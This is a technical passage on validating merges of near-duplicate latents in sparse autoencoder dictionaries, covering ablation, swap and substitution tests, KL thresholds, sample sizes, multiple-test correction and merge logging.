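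Several methods that reduce redundancy during training pass this test. *C²R*, which penalises similar latents, reports cross-entropy and KL no worse than those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Like the results from Choi and colleagues' comparable penalty, this is weak evidence about merging latents in a finished dictionary.

A pass also doesn't show that researchers can still detect the same features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares standard SAEs with two versions whose encoders score latents by cosine similarity instead of dot product. All three had nearly the same KL score, 0.984 to 0.985, on a scale where 1 means that splicing in the SAE's reconstruction leaves the logits unchanged. But when a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent, its average score over eight datasets was 0.667 with the standard SAE and 0.808 or 0.813 with the cosine versions.

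Merging can also produce the opposite mismatch. Replacing the two bracket latents with one could lose the code detector even if the KL divergence stays at zero on any text.

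## Testing each merge for a lost feature

A merge that damages a rare feature barely changes the average loss, so a compressed dictionary can pass the splicing test with features missing. To find them, a researcher has to test the merges one at a time, on the tokens where their latents fire:

1. Collect held-out tokens on which each parent fires.
2. Ablate each parent, then both together, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in place.
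3. Compare the resulting changes in the model's output.
4. Substitute the merged latent for its parents and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions on the same tokens.

Published studies already use the ablations. The substitution and the rule for judging its result are proposals based on published methods, and nobody seems to have tried them on a merged dictionary.

### The steps in detail

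The held-out tokens should come from documents not used to train the SAE, find the pair or fit the merged encoder row. They fall into four groups: tokens on which only the first parent fires, only the second fires, both fire, or the merged latent fires but neither parent does. Each group needs its own result, because a merge can work for the more common parent and fail for the other. In the article and possessive latents that Zhang and Wang describe, the first fired alone on 309 tokens, the second alone on 50, and both on 7. If a merge did 0.4 nats of damage on each of the 50 tokens and none on the rest, the average over all 366 would be only 0.055 nats.

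To ablate latent $j$, the researcher sets its activation to zero after the encoder has run, so that no other latent takes its place in the top $k$. The reconstruction becomes $\hat h - z_j d_j$. Adding back the SAE's error, $h-\hat h$, gives

$$(\hat h - z_j d_j) + (h - \hat h) = h - z_j d_j.$$

The model now receives its own activation minus one latent's contribution. Without the error term, the output would also change because of everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, which can easily outweigh the effect of one latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the error term when measuring how ablation affects a task. For another analysis, it omits the term from both runs and compares $\hat h - z_j d_j$ with $\hat h$. This also isolates the latent's effect, but in a model that the SAE's reconstruction error has already impaired.

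On tokens where both parents fire, the researcher can compare the two output changes directly, using causal similarity. On the other tokens one parent is silent, so ablating it changes nothing and there is nothing to compare. A swap gets around this. On a token where the first parent fires alone with strength $z$, the researcher runs the later layers on

$$h + z\,(d_2 - d_1),$$

as if the second parent had fired there at the same strength. If the prediction barely changes, the two directions have the same effect in that context. This is a proposed extension of the test in which Zhang and Wang added each direction at positions where neither latent fired. The swap uses real firings instead.

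The swap is a sensitive warning because it moves the activation twice as far as a merge to the mean. In the earlier example with a decoder cosine of 0.9 and sensitive later layers, the merge produces a KL divergence of 0.38 nats, while the swap changes a probability of 0.90 to 0.10, a KL divergence of 1.80 nats.

For the last step, let $z_m$ be the merged latent's activation and $m$ its decoder direction. The researcher runs the later layers on

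$$h - z_1 d_1 - z_2 d_2 + z_m m$$

and measures the KL divergence from the original prediction. If the result is poor, a second run shows why. It replaces $z_m$ with the best possible strength, $(z_1d_1+z_2d_2)\cdot m$. If that removes the damage, the merged direction is fine and the encoder row is at fault. With TopK, a further run should let all the latents compete again, because the merge can change which others fire.

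The KL from a merge should be compared with the KL from removing both parents. Suppose removing both changes the prediction by 0.020 nats and merging them changes it by 0.015. Although 0.015 nats looks small, the merge has lost much of the parents' effect. If removing both parents changes nothing, a low KL for the merge is not evidence in its favour, because there was no effect to lose.

### A different effect or a different firing condition

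A merge can lose a feature in two ways, and the KL divergence detects only one of them.

The parents may affect the output differently. The crops and flowers latents do if the later layers use the part that separates them. Both the swap and the substitution produce a high KL on such a pair.

The parents may instead have the same effect but fire under different conditions, like the two bracket latents. In that case, neither the swap nor a well-fitted merge shows any damage. If the article and possessive latents were merged perfectly, the new latent would fire on 366 tokens in the sample. The possessive latent fired on only 57 of those, so anyone using the merged latent to find possessives would be right 16% of the time.

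To measure this second loss, a researcher can record which parent fired on each token and try to predict it from the compressed dictionary. The merged latent's activation alone will usually predict the parent poorly, but the other latents may help. For example, if the dictionary has a separate latent for Python code, that latent and the merged bracket latent together still identify a bracket in code. The distinction then survives, though no single latent represents it. If the whole compressed dictionary predicts the parent much worse than the full one did, the merge has lost that information.

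### How near-duplicates distort an ablation

Ablating one parent alone can make it look unimportant, because its near-duplicate still carries part of the concept.

Suppose two tokens share all the probability, and both parents fire and write in the same direction. Each parent adds 3 to the correct token's logit, giving that token a lead of 6 and a probability of 0.998. Ablating one parent leaves a lead of 3 and a probability of 0.953, a KL divergence of 0.04 nats. Ablating both leaves a probability of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, nearly nine times the sum of the two single effects. A researcher who tested the parents one at a time might therefore conclude that neither matters much.

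*Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the latents behind a chatbot's assistant persona, gives this as one reason for not relying on ablation. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour the researchers had already tied to it. Another cause they mention is that the model can read the same information from several tokens, each with its own latents. A joint ablation should therefore remove both parents wherever they fire in the passage, not only at the token under study.

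A third latent that nearly duplicates the two being merged (the parents) can also hide the loss of a feature. The first merge passes the test because the third latent still carries the feature, and a later merge then removes the last copy. To prevent this, the researcher can find each parent's nearest neighbours by decoder cosine similarity, ablate the parents together with any neighbours that fire in the same passages, and jointly test merges that involve the same neighbourhood.

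There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared the effect of ablating each latent with that latent's highest decoder cosine similarity to any other latent. The two had a rank correlation of 0.22 in a Gemma Scope dictionary, but no clear correlation in two dictionaries with fewer near-duplicates. Noël takes this as a sign that near-duplicates distort ablation. However, masking by itself should make latents with close neighbours look weaker, and in the Gemma Scope dictionary they had larger effects. Dominant latents tend to have more near-duplicates, so their greater strength may outweigh any masking.

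Single ablations can also exaggerate. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which two latents together write a vector of length one, and the parts of their directions that point elsewhere cancel. If their decoder cosine is $c$, ablating either one leaves a squared error of

$$\frac{1}{2+2c},$$

while ablating both leaves an error of 1. At $c=0.9$ the single ablation gives 0.26, so it understates the pair. At $c=-0.98$ it gives 25, because it leaves the other latent's sideways part with nothing to cancel it. Two merge candidates with similar decoders can't cancel each other like this, but either may cancel with a latent outside the merge.

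Delisle and Tan found this on a large scale in real models. A few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in some coordinates, so most of the activation variance lies along a single direction. After TopK training, many latents jointly write that direction. In GPT-2, ablating the 50 most important latents one at a time gave effects that added up to 4.83 nats, but ablating 455 latents related to the dominant direction together raised the loss by only 2.39 nats. Removing just the sideways parts of the top 50, one latent at a time, reproduced 97.5% of their summed effect. A parent whose decoder points partly along the dominant direction therefore needs a joint test with the latents that fire beside it. Delisle and Tan's cut-off, a squared cosine of 0.01 with that direction, selects about 1% to 4% of live latents in nine models.

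Joint ablation works best when all the ablated latents act on the same prompts. Hoang and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire at the last token of almost every prompt in a task. In one task, each prompt assigns labels to sets of arbitrary trigger words, and the model has to give the label whose triggers appear in the question. Of the roughly 65,000 latents in a TopK SAE, nine met the criterion. The researchers kept only examples that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the nine latents together cut it to 18.4%. As a control, they ablated 20 other sets of nine, matched for how often and how strongly the latents fire, and accuracy averaged 93.6%.

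The comparison shows that the nine latents matter as a set, but not that each one is necessary. The result also depends on the SAE. For the same task, 25 latents in a ReLU SAE met the criterion, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 76.5%.

A joint ablation that changes little is harder to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes latents at layer 9 of GPT-2 that each respond to one name in the indirect-object task. Ablating one lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and did almost nothing on the others. The model was still correct on 98% of prompts with fifteen ablated together, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. But each latent matters mainly for its own name, so most of the fifteen had little effect on any one prompt. A drop of 0.67 is also too small to make the model choose the wrong name if the correct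 name's logit normally leads by around 3, as it did on the prompts that Makelov and colleagues used. Accuracy can stay high while predictions get worse, so a merge test should also record the KL.

### Where in the text to measure

A latent fires on many tokens, and the effect of ablating it varies by token. Most researchers measure this effect at the token where the latent fires most strongly. Noël points out that this token depends on the dictionary, so changing the dictionary also changes where they measure.

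Noël matched latents between published Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and checked whether both latents in each pair fired most strongly on the same token. In two comparisons, they did so in only 60.2% and 52.3% of pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.90, and in 11.2% and 10.5% of pairs with a cosine between 0.50 and 0.60. Across all 15 pairings of six dictionaries, the rate ranged from 30% to 48%.

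Noël then trained six TopK SAEs from the same starting weights, changing one training choice in each, so that a given latent had the same origin in all six. When each SAE's latents were measured at their own strongest tokens, 7.6% of the variance in measured effects appeared to come from the same latent having different effects in different SAEs. When all six SAEs were measured at the same tokens, this share fell to about zero. On a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under a different rule for choosing the shared tokens. Measuring at shared tokens covers only latents that fire on the same tokens in all six SAEs.

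These experiments compare dictionaries without merging latents, but a merge also changes the dictionary. The merged latent may fire most strongly on a token that was not the strongest for either original latent. A researcher who measured each latent on its own strongest token would then be comparing effects in different sentences. Choosing the list of tokens before measuring, and running every version of the dictionary on all of them, avoids this problem.

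The list should be a random sample of firings, both weak and strong. In an early analysis by Noël, differences between the tokens on which a latent fires accounted for 67.4% of the variance in measured effects, more than differences between latents did. Activation strength, rank and position in the text together explained only 0.5% of that variation, so nobody can pick in advance the few firings that will reveal any damage.

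Several smaller choices also affect the result:

- The first token usually has to go. Including it changed the variance explained by a Gemma Scope dictionary from 0.863 to −3.5. Delisle and Tan found that leaving it out removed the dominant direction in Llama 3.1 8B, whose share of the variance dropped from 97% to 3%, but not in Qwen2.5-7B, where it stayed at 99.7%.
- Later tokens matter, especially for early layers. In Gemma 2 2B, Noël found that the KL three tokens after an ablation was 38% of its original size at layer 5, 36% at layer 12, and 2% at layer 24.
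- Raw effects favour strong latents. An ablation removes a larger vector when the latent fires more strongly. In one of Noël's comparisons, dividing the KL by the length of the removed vector reversed the conclusion. For a merge, the raw KL is the right measure of damage, while the scaled version is fairer for comparing the parents' roles.

A test that checks latents only at the last token of a prompt can miss one that fires earlier. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports 548 latent-task pairs in which ablating the latent had a noticeable effect. In 213 of them, the latent never fired at the last token. To test a merge, the researcher should substitute the merged latent wherever it or its parents fire, and can then measure the effect both at those positions and at the answer.

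### Latents whose effect changes with the context

Some latents have a clear function but no fixed effect on the logits. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt raises the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

Hoang and colleagues measured how common this is, using latents that fired reliably in four tasks: copying from a repeated sequence, finding a label, applying an invented rule, and translating words. They ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts, recorded how all the logits changed, and checked whether the changes followed a simple pattern, such as one shared direction or a small subspace.

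| Pattern of the output changes | Selected latents |
|---|---|
| Undefined: neither the patterns nor the looser alternatives fitted | 159 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 74 |
| One shared direction | 3 |
| A small shared subspace | 3 |
| Total | 239 |

"Undefined" means that the method found no supported pattern, which doesn't prove that none exists. The total also covers three SAEs and counts a latent once for each task it was selected for. In the TopK SAE, for example, four of the five copying latents are also among the nine for finding a label. The tasks also require a different answer in almost every prompt, so some variation was inevitable. Latents that Hoang and colleagues selected for identifying a city's country were more regular. In the TopK SAE, 36% of those with enough contexts had some low-dimensional structure, but only 14 of 1,167 had a single direction.

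A researcher checking a merge should therefore not compare the parents by their average effect or by a list of the words they make more likely. If a copying latent raises a different token's logit by the same amount in each of 64 contexts, the average change is only one eighth as long as each individual change. Two copying latents could both have averages near zero, and comparing those averages would not show whether one latent can replace the other. Causal similarity avoids this problem by comparing the changes token by token. The KL after a swap or a merge also avoids it, because it measures changes in the output distribution regardless of which words become more or less likely.

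The test text also needs variety. If the copied word is the same in every example, a copying latent looks like a latent for that word, and a merge that stops it from working on other words may pass the test.

### How many firings a test needs

A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 is expected to fire 30 times in 3 million tokens of text. The actual number could easily be anywhere from 20 to 41, so being 95% sure of at least 30 firings takes about 4 million tokens.

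Suppose the researcher sets a limit beforehand, such as 0.1 nats of KL, and counts a firing as harmed if the merge exceeds it. (When two tokens are equally likely, this corresponds to one of them rising from 50% to 71%.) If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent firings is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result:

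$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test finds no harm in 30 firings, the merge could still harm up to about 10% of them in general use. Finding none in 300 lowers that bound to 1%, but collecting 300 firings takes about 30 million tokens for a latent that fires once per 100,000. If a merge harms 5% of firings, a test with 30 has a 21% chance of missing the harm, while a test with 300 is almost certain to find it.

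The formula assumes that firings are independent. If 300 firings come from only 100 documents, and those in the same document succeed or fail together, the bound rises from 1% to 3%. The safe approach is to count documents instead of firings, or to use one randomly chosen firing from each document.

One pass over the text can collect firings for every candidate merge. The earlier estimate for a dictionary of 65,536 latents gave 328 pairs of clear duplicates. We test 300 firings of each of the two parents in a pair, and each firing takes five runs: unchanged, ablated, swapped, merged, and merged at the best strength. The total is $328\times600\times5=984{,}000$ runs, which is feasible for a small model.

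Testing rare features takes less text if the text is chosen to make them fire. If a latent fires once in 100,000 tokens of web text but once in 500 tokens of legal text, 300 expected firings require 150,000 tokens of legal text instead of 30 million tokens of web text. The resulting bound applies only to legal text, so the sample should also include any firings found in other text. Targeting matters most for high-stakes features, such as a latent that a monitor uses to detect malicious code. For these features, the researcher can collect or write examples of the relevant behaviour, including disguised ones, along with harmless text that looks similar.

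### Accepting, undoing or refining a merge

The researcher needs at least two separate sets of documents: a selection set for finding pairs, fitting encoder rows and choosing limits, and a test set for deciding whether each merge passes. The researcher should test each merge on the test set only once. If a merge fails and the researcher refits it, the new version needs fresh documents, because repeated attempts on the same ones will eventually produce a pass by luck.

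Results found on one dataset can disappear on new data. Li selected eight pairs of latents for which a prediction that takes little compute had disagreed with the ablation test in every half of two image sets. On a third set, the disagreement clearly persisted for only one pair. Noël withdrew five claims during the study, and found that every proposed mechanism that had held up on 96 text sequences failed on 384. Suvorikova and colleagues guard against this by selecting latents on half of their documents and measuring them on the other half.

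Testing hundreds of merges also requires a correction for multiple tests. Suvorikova and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, in 120 comparisons of how latents correspond on two topics. The differences remained significant in 91 of them. The correction there guards against falsely claiming a difference, but in a merge test the worse mistake is calling a harmful merge safe. Using the same procedure unchanged would make harm harder to establish, and so make bad merges easier to accept.

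The correction should instead raise the evidence needed to accept a merge. To keep the chance of one or more wrong acceptances among 328 merges at 5%, each test may have an error rate of only $0.05/328$. A 10% bound on harm then requires 84 clean firings instead of 29, and a 1% bound requires 875 instead of 299. Someone who can tolerate a few bad merges might skip the correction for ordinary features and keep it for high-stakes ones.

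The following proposed rule combines the tests. The choice of limits depends on how the dictionary will be used.

| Result on the test documents | Decision |
|---|---|
| Too few firings of either parent | Keep both latents until targeted text supplies more |
| Enough firings, but removing both parents has no measurable effect | Judge the merge by what the latents detect, since KL can't decide |
| Harm within the limit for each parent, and no useful difference in when they fire | Accept |
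| Harm within the limit, but a useful difference in when they fire | Share one decoder direction and keep both encoder rows |
| Harm above the limit that disappears at the best strength, or many firings where neither parent fired | Refit the encoder row and test on fresh documents |
| Harm above the limit even at the best strength | Undo the merge |

The default is to keep latents separate, which adds little to the dictionary's size. Leaving a pair unmerged in the Gemma 2 2B dictionary keeps one extra latent, or 4,608 of the 302 million weights. If a latent fires once in ten million tokens, collecting 300 firings would take 3 billion tokens of ordinary text, and merging the pair would save too little space to justify that work.

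A researcher can accept a merge despite an occasional harmed firing if they allowed for it in advance. One harmed firing in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the rate of harmed firings. For a high-stakes feature, though, someone should read the harmed passage before accepting the merge, because it may be exactly the kind of case the latent is needed to detect.

Every merge also needs a log entry with the parents' encoder rows, biases, thresholds, decoder directions, index numbers and labels. The entry should record the version of the merged latent, the documents used and the results for each parent. For Gemma 2 2B, the vectors and biases of two parents come to 9,218 numbers, about 18 kilobytes at two bytes each, so 328 merges take up about 6 megabytes. A researcher who later notices a missing distinction can use the log to restore that pair without undoing the other merges.

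Restoring a pair is exact only if the rest of the dictionary hasn't changed. If the researcher refitted the other latents after merging, some of them may now produce part of the parents' output, and restoring the parents would add that part twice. The log should therefore include a copy of the dictionary from before each refit. After restoring a pair to a refitted dictionary, the researcher has to test that pair and its neighbours again.
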